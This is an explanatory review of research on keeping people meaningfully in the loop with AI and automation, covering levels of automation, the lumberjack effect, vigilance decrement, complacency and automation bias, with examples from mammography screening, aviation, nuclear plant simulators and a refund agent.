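# Designing AI systems that keep people meaningfully in the loop

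## What does it mean for a person to be meaningfully in the loop?

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, armies and software companies rely on it, and European law requires it for high-risk AI systems. People usually call this having a "human in the loop", but the phrase means only that a person is present somewhere in the process, not that they could notice an error and correct it. Automation researchers have studied that ability since pilots began to share control with computers.

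One AI tool used in German breast cancer screening puts radiologists in two different positions, depending on how it rates a scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI support. If the software rates a scan as highly suspicious, the radiologist first reads it unaided. An alert appears only if the radiologist judges the scan unsuspicious, marking the region of concern and prompting a second look. If the software rates a scan as highly unsuspicious, the radiologist sees it tagged "normal" in the worklist before reading it.

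Two radiologists might use this viewer differently. One forms an opinion before seeing any of the software's output. The other opens a scan tagged normal, glances at it and clicks "accept". Both count as humans in the loop, since no result goes out until they submit a report. Nothing in the German study shows that its radiologists behaved like the second. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, compared with 99 seconds on scans in the alert category and 30 seconds on scans in neither, but a healthy scan may simply take less time to read.

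### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot complete a step until that person acts or approves. A person is on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while they watch and can step in. A person is out of the loop when they have no part in the process or have lost track of it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch. For example, payment software has a gate if it sends a payment only after a clerk approves it, and a switch if it sends the payment after thirty seconds unless the clerk objects.

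One machine can have both a gate and a switch. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change (a gate) and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch). It also brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so a person can only adjust the braking settings beforehand. A claim that a product keeps a human in the loop therefore means little unless we know which step it refers to.

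Baum and Laux argue that requiring a person to approve every decision is not necessarily safer than giving them the ability to intervene. Someone who approves every decision without judging any of them does not oversee the process, and may catch fewer problems than a well-prepared person who can intervene when needed.

The phrase is confusing partly because three fields took it up for different purposes. In aviation and process control, "loop" probably comes from engineering, where a control loop is the circuit of sensing a system's state and adjusting it. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described leaving the controller out while a computer directed the planes. In experiments over the following decade, pilots who were out of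 the loop were slower to detect changes in how the controls behaved, and recovered less well, than pilots who kept flying by hand. In this tradition, being out of the loop is a condition that a person falls into. Merat and colleagues separate its physical side (hands off the wheel) from its mental side (attention elsewhere), because a driver can give up steering and still watch the road.

In the weapons debate, the same terms are used to classify machines. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that a human operator can override, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that act with no human input. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but supervision was very limited. DiNapoli's *The End of the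 Loop* (2026) explains the three terms in much the same way for the US military. The word "meaningful" also entered the vocabulary through this debate. Human Rights Watch (2016) took meaningful human control to guarantee that human perception and judgment inform each decision to use lethal force.

In machine learning, the human in the loop is usually a source of data. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes people in this tradition as "oracles" who label the examples the system selects, while the AI keeps control of the decision process. Some variants give people more say. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) also lists interactive learning, which includes using human feedback to shape chatbots, and machine teaching, in which experts direct what the model learns. Still, someone who labels images counts as in the loop, even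 though they may never see what the finished system does with a patient.

AI agents, which carry out many steps with tools such as file editors or email, combine the three traditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent has to prevent unintended harm, as a pilot would, and authorise consequential actions, as a weapons operator would. The user's responses may also become training data.

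### Complementary and substitutive designs

How much a person matters to the result depends on more than their position in the process. In a complementary design, the quality of the result depends on something the person contributes, while in a substitutive design, the system does the person's work and their contribution disappears or becomes nominal. Often the same model could be used in either design. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a test of software that reads prostate biopsies, names four jobs that one system could do: first reader, safety check on a second reading, triage tool or quality control. No pathologist used the software in the test, so the results could not show which job would suit it best.

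Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025) show more clearly how much the choice matters in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*. They used spinal X-rays from two completed drug trials, in which two radiologists had scored each patient for structural damage. They trained a model to produce the same score, which it did with only moderate accuracy, and simulated two ways of using it. As an "independent reader", the model replaced the second radiologist and its score counted towards the final figure. As a "supporting reader", the model did not contribute to the final figure. If its score disagreed with the first radiologist's, a second radiologist had to read the images, which happened for about 60% of patients.

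With the trained model, both arrangements gave an average damage score of about 10 points, as did two radiologists. Chen and colleagues then substituted a model that produced random scores. As independent reader, it raised the average to 18.9. As supporting reader, it did little harm, because its scores differed so often from the first radiologist's that patients were sent to a second, though this wiped out the savings. The independent reader also did poorly in a more realistic test, when they applied the trained model to the other trial, whose patients had far less spinal damage. It gave a starting score of 1.18 in the treatment group, compared with 0.78 from two radiologists and 0.73 with the supporting reader. The study simulated these arrangements using existing scores, so it did not test how seeing a model's output might sway a reader.

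### Four conditions for effective oversight

That influence on judgment is central to the account of effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues from there that an effective overseer needs four things and nothing more: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The two radiologists do not meet all four conditions equally well.

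Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Both radiologists have it. In the AI-supported group of the German study, the scans of 8,032 women went to a consensus conference of radiologists even though the software had tagged them normal, and 20 of these women turned out to have cancer. Sterz and colleagues contrast real power with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. An override can be similarly ineffective if the overseer has only a split second to use it.

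Epistemic access means sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The radiologists differ in this because the one who clicks "accept" has seen the software's answer first, and a first answer tends to draw attention to whatever agrees with it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the marking was false, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when reading unaided, but only 23% when they saw the marking. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The percentages are rough because each experience group supplied just 30 readings per condition, but they suggest that expertise protects epistemic access.

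An obvious remedy, which Sterz and colleagues suggest, is for people to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. But *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports an imaging experiment in which participants who committed to a provisional answer first found the AI's advice less useful than those who saw the advice first. Forming an opinion first also doesn't guarantee independence. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who consulted an AI agent as a separate step, after forming hypotheses, converged on its answers more than physicians who worked alongside it throughout. The study had only 11 physicians, with different people in each group, and some of the convergence corrected real mistakes. Still, the radiologist who reads first may give way too easily when the alert appears.

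Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles fails this condition if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, however willing the person is. The radiologist with the tagged scans faces a similar problem. In the AI-supported group, radiologists found about one cancer for every 7,700 scans that the software had tagged normal, compared with about one in 160 across the whole study. Reading scans unaided is repetitive too, but the radiologist has to form an opinion on each one.

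The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce risks while giving other interests their due. Nothing on the two screens distinguishes the radiologists on this condition. Their employer has much influence over whether they meet it. Having to explain their decisions can make people more careful, but if they must file a report for every override, some will stop overriding. Conflicting duties also undermine oversight. A hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and guard against unfair rankings may neglect one duty for the other.

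On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. A radiologist who lacks the knowledge or the attention to catch an error would not be fully responsible for it, even if their name is on the report.

The two radiologists can be hard to tell apart by how often they agree with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans it classed as negative and 84% of those it classed as positive. Careful radiologists with an accurate tool would agree that often, and so might radiologists who click "accept" on nearly everything. The four conditions alone are not enough to distinguish them, because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given setting. The conditions are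 a good guide to what can go wrong, but finding out whether oversight works requires counting the errors that overseers find and correct.

### What overseers need to know, and who they are

Human factors research describes in more detail what an overseer needs to know. Situation awareness, as Mica Endsley defined it in 1988, has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A radiologist might notice a cluster of white specks, understand that it could be malignant, and anticipate what it may become by the next screening. The radiologist should also be aware of the software at all three levels, by seeing that a tag is present, knowing what kinds of scan the software misjudges, and expecting trouble when the next such scan comes up. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites an analysis in which Endsley found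 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance.

The National Academies also see a limit to what awareness can achieve. When an AI system works very fast or handles very large volumes, they do not expect people on the loop to catch errors before they happen. People can still switch the system off or change how it behaves from then on. Some oversight therefore falls to people who never look at individual cases.

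*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds its framework around this division of labour. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, for which someone has to assign people, train them and give them authority. The framework separates the task, including the AI system and its users, from oversight of the task, in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Oversight has at least three layers. For software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the layers are roughly as follows.

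| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The AI output for this patient | Ignore or override it, correct the report, alert other teams |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of errors and changes in performance over many cases | Restrict or suspend the software, have it retrained |
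| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audits, complaints and reports of harm | Order changes, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

One person can fill several of these roles. A radiologist who uses the software to reach a diagnosis is also its real-time overseer, which makes it harder to keep a critical distance. Where this is unavoidable, Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

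The framework also distinguishes three things that effective oversight might achieve, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires the person to recognise a bad output even though the system presents it like any other. Synergy requires the person to correct bad outputs and accept good ones reliably enough that person and AI together do better than either would alone.

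The German study shows why even a good arrangement may not last. Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 57% of scans tagged normal. When radiologists read every scan, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher in the AI-supported group than in the group without AI. With the tagged scans unread, the modelled rate was still 16.7% higher, and the programme would have recalled 15% fewer women than the group without AI. The study was observational and the scenario hypothetical, but screening programmes are short of radiologists, and leaving those scans unread would save a lot of work. Any attempt to keep people meaningfully in the loop therefore has to address whether designers can build systems in which overseers really do find and correct errors, and whether those designs will last once a system that needs less of the person costs less and performs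 about as well.

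## How much should be automated, and at which stage of a task?

A designer who wants overseers to find errors has to decide early which parts of the work to leave to them. Researchers have looked for a general rule for this since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. One chapter compared people with the machines of the day in 11 statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints them in full, and the table paraphrases them.

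| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
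| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than their list, which, read literally, implies automating whatever a machine does better and giving the rest to a person. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would do in future, and noted that cost, training and maintaining skills also mattered. Several entries on the left have since become doubtful. Computers now store and retrieve far more than people can, and the German screening software finds patterns in X-rays.

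De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation of what drives automation, with machines taking over where they outperform people. That is plausible as a description, but as a design rule it works against complementary designs, because the person's share of the work shrinks each time the machine improves. The rule also gives no guidance on tasks that both do well or neither does well, and some critics argue that dividing up tasks is the wrong place to start. Engineers still find the list worth testing. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) studied how a person and a robot should divide control of position and force in a physical task.

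### Levels and stages

Fitts's list gives each task either to a person or to a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation, which include many ways for a person and a machine to share a task. The table paraphrases the version that became standard.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
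| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

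In Baum and Laux's terms, level 5 is a gate and level 6 is a switch. From level 7 up, the person finds out about an action only after it has happened, if at all.

Most of this scale is about choosing what to do, but a machine can also help before or after that choice. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

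Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The shop could set up the same agent in at least six ways.

| Setting | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Agent gathers messages and order history | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Analyst | Agent | Agent judges whether the claim fits the shop's policy | Clerk | Clerk |
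| Adviser | Agent | Agent | Agent suggests one response (level 4) | Clerk |
| Gate | Agent | Agent | Agent suggests, clerk approves (level 5) | Agent |
| Switch | Agent | Agent | Agent decides unless the clerk objects within ten minutes (level 6) | Agent |
| Autonomous | Agent | Agent | Agent decides and reports afterwards (level 7) | Agent |

A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates later stages of the task or has more authority at the same stage. Each setting in the table is more automated than the one above it. The measure is only ordinal, so we can say that the adviser is more automated than the analyst but not by how much. Some designs cannot be ranked against each other. For example, one agent might judge every claim by itself and leave the response to the clerk, while another might leave the judging to the clerk and then suggest a response. The first has more authority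 and the second works at a later stage, and there is no agreed way to weigh authority against stage.

A product's label can also misrepresent how much it automates. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate people's decisions when they mean to support them. They class an AI adviser that recommends an answer and explains it as high automation, because it has already analysed the case and selected a response, leaving the user to supervise. Their moderate category includes tools that present evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending one.

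### What happens when the automation fails?

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested how much these choices matter. Thirty people did a simulated control task while the researchers varied whether the person or the computer monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out. The automation failed several times during the trials.

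People benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while the automation worked. After it failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, so giving people a share of every function does not guarantee a better result.

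Automating the final action may also affect the tasks that stay manual. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots did tracking and monitoring tasks by hand while a computer helped with targeting. They responded faster on the monitoring task when they controlled the weapon's release than when the computer found, identified and fired at the target without them.

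Experiments of this kind were mostly small, and their results conflicted. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and again by an outcome such as performance. They treated two conditions as tied on the outcome if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

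They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It runs from +1, when the rankings match exactly, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, we compare every possible pair of conditions:

τ = (C − D) / √(A × B)

C is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher on the outcome, and D is the number in which it scored lower. A is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and B is the number that differ on the outcome. If there are no ties, the denominator is the number of pairs.

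In one of the 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some worked by hand and the others had one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed faults, the second also listed the actions needed, and the third also carried them out once the student confirmed. When the students later had to manage without their aid, only those used to the third aid had difficulty. The more automated aid therefore led to worse performance in two of the three possible pairs of aids, and the remaining pair was tied. This gives a tau of (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2), or −0.82.

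Onnasch and colleagues averaged these values across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | As the degree of automation rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | People and automation together do better |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | People do worse |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 | Workload falls, though the result just misses statistical significance |
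| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Awareness falls |

Wickens named this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares correct automation to a standing tree and failing automation to a falling one.

The results behind these averages varied considerably. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. Performance after a breakdown fell in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so a value of −0.34 does not mean that performance dropped by a third. Designers have to weigh a routine gain against a larger but rarer loss when the automation fails, so they need to know the size of both and how often failures happen.

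Tau can also miss harm that comes from automating one function. Endsley and Kaber's experiment contributed a tau of only 0.025 for performance after failure, although they found that people recovered less well when the computer had been carrying out the actions. The value was low because tau measures steady trends, and the harm did not rise steadily from one level of automation to the next.

In the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk after a failure, so they found no level low enough to bring the benefits without added risk. This result does not support the earlier recommendation, by Endsley and some other researchers, to use medium levels of automation to get most of the benefit with little of the harm.

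### The step from analysis to action

Some increases in automation seemed to carry much more risk than others. Six of the experiments compared automation that stopped at analysing information with automation that also helped to select an action, which is the step from analyst to adviser in the refund example. In these six, the average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down.

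Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, just as people remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. If designers are worried about people having to take over from the automation, Onnasch and colleagues advise keeping those people at least partly involved in both choosing actions and carrying them out.

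The figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three Berlin researchers ran both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students had trouble when their aid carried out the actions, but not when it selected actions and left them to do the work. That result places the danger one stage later, when the system goes from selecting actions to carrying them out, and it fits Endsley and Kaber's finding about that stage. The evidence that people should keep some part in acting is therefore better than the evidence for drawing the line exactly between analysis and selection.

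Separate evidence comes from experiments in which an aid gave wrong advice. The meta-analysis did not count these results as performance after failure because it reserved that category for complete breakdowns. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended actions. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of military command decisions, where wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended a single best option.

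Stopping automation at analysis may do less to help people detect wrong advice than to help them take over after a breakdown. In the life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs of automation bias with every aid the students used. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. The inexperienced readers who accepted false markings on brain scans were also using software that only analysed images.

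More automation does not always make people check less. In a life-support task, Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator objected. People who had used the more automated aid coped better after a complete breakdown, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the two groups worked under different time pressure and improved a lot with practice, so it is unclear how much the design contributed.

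### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most people in the 18 experiments were students working on tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the experiments used anyone else. Of those four, only a study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no significant effect.

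Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief valves using a computerised procedure system with four degrees of automation, starting with fully manual. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. On the lumberjack account, crews with more automation should have been less aware of the situation and worse at dealing with the stuck valve. Instead, their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and neither their workload nor their handling of the failure changed significantly.

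Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. The valve stuck, but the procedure system kept working and gave no bad instructions. A working system designed to help people manage faults could easily improve their performance when a fault occurs, and it might help more the more it does.

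Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They have also explained that the stuck valve kept the procedure system from going on to its next step, so the crews did lose its support at that point. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation incidents to argue that the usual definition is too narrow. In real accidents, automation often works as designed, but with a faulty sensor or in conditions its designers did not foresee.

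The experiment suggests that a working aid doesn't necessarily weaken a trained crew's response to a fault elsewhere in the plant. It doesn't show what crews would do if the procedure system gave them the wrong step, which is how AI systems often fail.

Wickens and colleagues raised three other objections. The researchers measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings had been important, which is different from knowing the readings as events unfolded. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the other half of the trade-off. It had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the last objection by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance.

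The operators were less reassured than the performance data might suggest. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report that as the degree of automation increased, operators rated their cooperation with the system lower and reported more trouble with being out of the loop. They may have disliked an unfamiliar system, or noticed a risk that the study's scenarios did not expose.

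The same presentation dates the experiment to 2002 and describes a companion study from that year at a French simulator. There, more automation made routine work more efficient without affecting failure handling, workload or situation awareness. The study is weak evidence about operating crews, however, because the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

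Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a degree of automation is a meaningful property of a complex workplace. A power plant has many automatic controllers, safety limits and programs, which switch in and out as conditions change. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the levels that experts had assigned to six simulator scenarios and found that they could justify almost any classification by choosing a different formula. Similarly, several airlines dropped policies with fixed levels of automation because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not form a single scale.

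### What this means for AI

Despite the dispute, the National Academies think the older research can guide the design of AI. They expect AI that helps people understand a situation to be the most useful and the least likely to leave them out of the loop. They are more cautious about AI that recommends decisions, but think it may help if people can easily see the basis for its advice. They expect the worst problems from AI that performs a whole function, from gathering information to acting on it. They also found that medium levels of automation improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but usually not enough to keep people in the loop.

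For the refund agent, this would favour the analyst setting, or the adviser setting with clear reasons attached. A shop could still be right to prefer the autonomous setting. Refunds are small and the shop can correct many mistakes later, so the extra harm from a rare failure might cost less than the clerks' time. This reasoning would not apply to an agent that controls a chemical plant.

The level of automation can change while a system is in use. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level, for example when the person's performance drops. In adaptable automation, the person chooses it. A 2021 review cited by the National Academies found that people generally performed better, had a lower workload and were happier with adaptable automation, though few studies were available. The drawback is that people may be too busy to change the level when they badly need to.

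AI agents make the older scales harder to apply. An agent might only collect information at one step of a job, then delete a file without asking at the next. One person may also oversee several agents, each with different authority. The National Academies list this as a gap in the research, along with how people can regain situation awareness when a highly automated system runs into trouble.

The experiments described here don't settle whether the step from analysis to action is as risky with today's AI as it seemed to be with simpler aids. A direct test would give professionals the same AI model at the analyst, adviser and gate settings, let it make realistic mistakes, and count how many they caught. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment comes closest, since it used pilots and wrong advice, but it compared only two aids. The pilots could also feel from the aircraft's movements that the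 advice was wrong, whereas someone checking an AI's analysis of a contract or a scan has no such cue.

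## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Unlike a pilot who can feel that an aid is wrong, people who oversee AI usually have no such cue and must look for errors. After a long run of correct outputs, many look less. Researchers have three main explanations, which are easy to confuse because the result in each case is a missed error. People's attention may fail during a long watch. They may turn to other work because the machine seems to be working well, which is complacency if they monitor it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Or they may show automation bias, which means that instead of checking other evidence, they follow the machine's advice or assume nothing is wrong because it hasn't raised an alert.

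A clerk who approves an agent's refund decisions could let an error through in three ways. After an hour of reading decisions, the clerk may overlook a wrong figure on the screen. If customers are also calling, the clerk may not open the order history at all. Or the clerk may open it, see that it contradicts the agent, and approve the refund anyway. A rest break might solve the first problem, but probably not the other two.

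### Attention in long watches

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more and more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "clock test", people watched a pointer move in small steps and reported its rare double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the total loss occurred within 15 minutes.

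Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. A person might miss a signal because they can no longer tell it from the background, or because they have become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as correct detections:

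d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here d′ is sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from its absence. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a factory inspector catches 80% of faulty parts and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. This gives a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. An hour later, the inspector catches only 65% of faulty parts but wrongly rejects only 4% of good ones, which gives 0.39 + 1.75, or 2.14. The inspector can still tell good parts from bad as well as before, but misses many more faults because he or she now requires more evidence before rejecting a part.

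*Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes much of the decline to this kind of caution, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are and adjust their expectations. It reports real losses of sensitivity only in very demanding tasks, such as spotting faint signals among events that come quickly. The 2025 review suggests that people may also stop attending for a while because they look away or daydream. During these lapses they report nothing, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater caution.

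Whatever the explanation, people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. This is a problem for human oversight, because a better machine makes fewer errors, so its overseer may catch a smaller share of them.

Expertise may not do much to prevent lapses in attention. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that they occur regardless of skill or motivation, even in military personnel and experienced meditators. Practice did help in at least one experiment, in which Fisk and Schneider had people repeat a detection task several hundred times until it became automatic. Their performance then held steady throughout the watch. Such training probably works better for targets that always look alike than for the varied mistakes of an AI system.

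### Complacency when there is other work to do

Mackworth's volunteers had only the clock to watch, whereas most overseers have other work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether this matters. In a flight simulation, 40 people did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. They had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

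After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. For some people in the constant group, reliability was consistently low, so predictability may matter as well as a good record.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. When they also had a tracking task and fuel to manage, they seem to have looked elsewhere. This is the main reason to distinguish complacency from the fatigue of long monitoring, and it suggests that extra duties can weaken people's oversight even if they stay alert.

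Studies of partly automated cars test the same idea, some on real roads. These cars steer and control their own speed in certain conditions, but the driver has to keep watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared this kind of driving with manual driving.

| Outcome | Difference with automation on, in standard deviations |
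|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more |
| Side tasks such as texting, all studies | 0.28 more |
| Side tasks, simulator studies only | 0.76 more |
| Side tasks, on-road studies only | 0.11 more, not statistically significant |
| Mental workload | No significant difference |

The result for side tasks depends heavily on three simulator samples. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the research on side tasks and workload, but not in the research on where drivers look. The increase in looking away is therefore the most dependable finding. It does not show how much danger resulted, because the pooled figure mixes harmless glances with single glances longer than two seconds, which US safety guidelines focus mainly on.

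Drivers may relax as they get used to the automation. In one on-road study, drivers who had used it before did more side tasks when it was on, although drivers as a whole did not. Experimenters usually rode in the car, which may have discouraged some people from doing side tasks.

### Following the machine's advice, or its silence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite other evidence against it. The refund clerk makes an omission error by approving a fraudulent claim that the agent did not flag, and a commission error by refusing a valid claim because the agent recommended refusal.

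Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The volunteers with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied only on the flight instruments.

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to indicate, and as likely to follow its wrong directions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions, but no less likely to miss events the automation failed to indicate. One plausible reason is that the training taught people to question the automation's advice, but there is no advice to question when the automation misses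 an event.

Commission errors, in which people follow an aid's wrong advice, often happen because people don't check the advice. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which an aid gave a wrong diagnosis of a fault in a simulated life-support system. In one, 21% of participants followed it, and in the other, 75% did. Most of these people had not properly checked the diagnosis against the available readings. Only a minority of people who had checked all the necessary readings made the same mistake. Participants also checked less if they had never seen the aid fail during training.

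Some people check the evidence and still accept the machine's mistake. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some participants saw readings that contradicted the aid but discounted them. Others opened the right readings but did not seem to take them in, which the team called "looking-but-not-seeing". Giving overseers more evidence would do little to help either group.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains these findings together in terms of attention. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of the same tendency. People with several demands on their attention give less of it to whatever the machine seems to be handling, whether a process they should monitor or advice they should verify.

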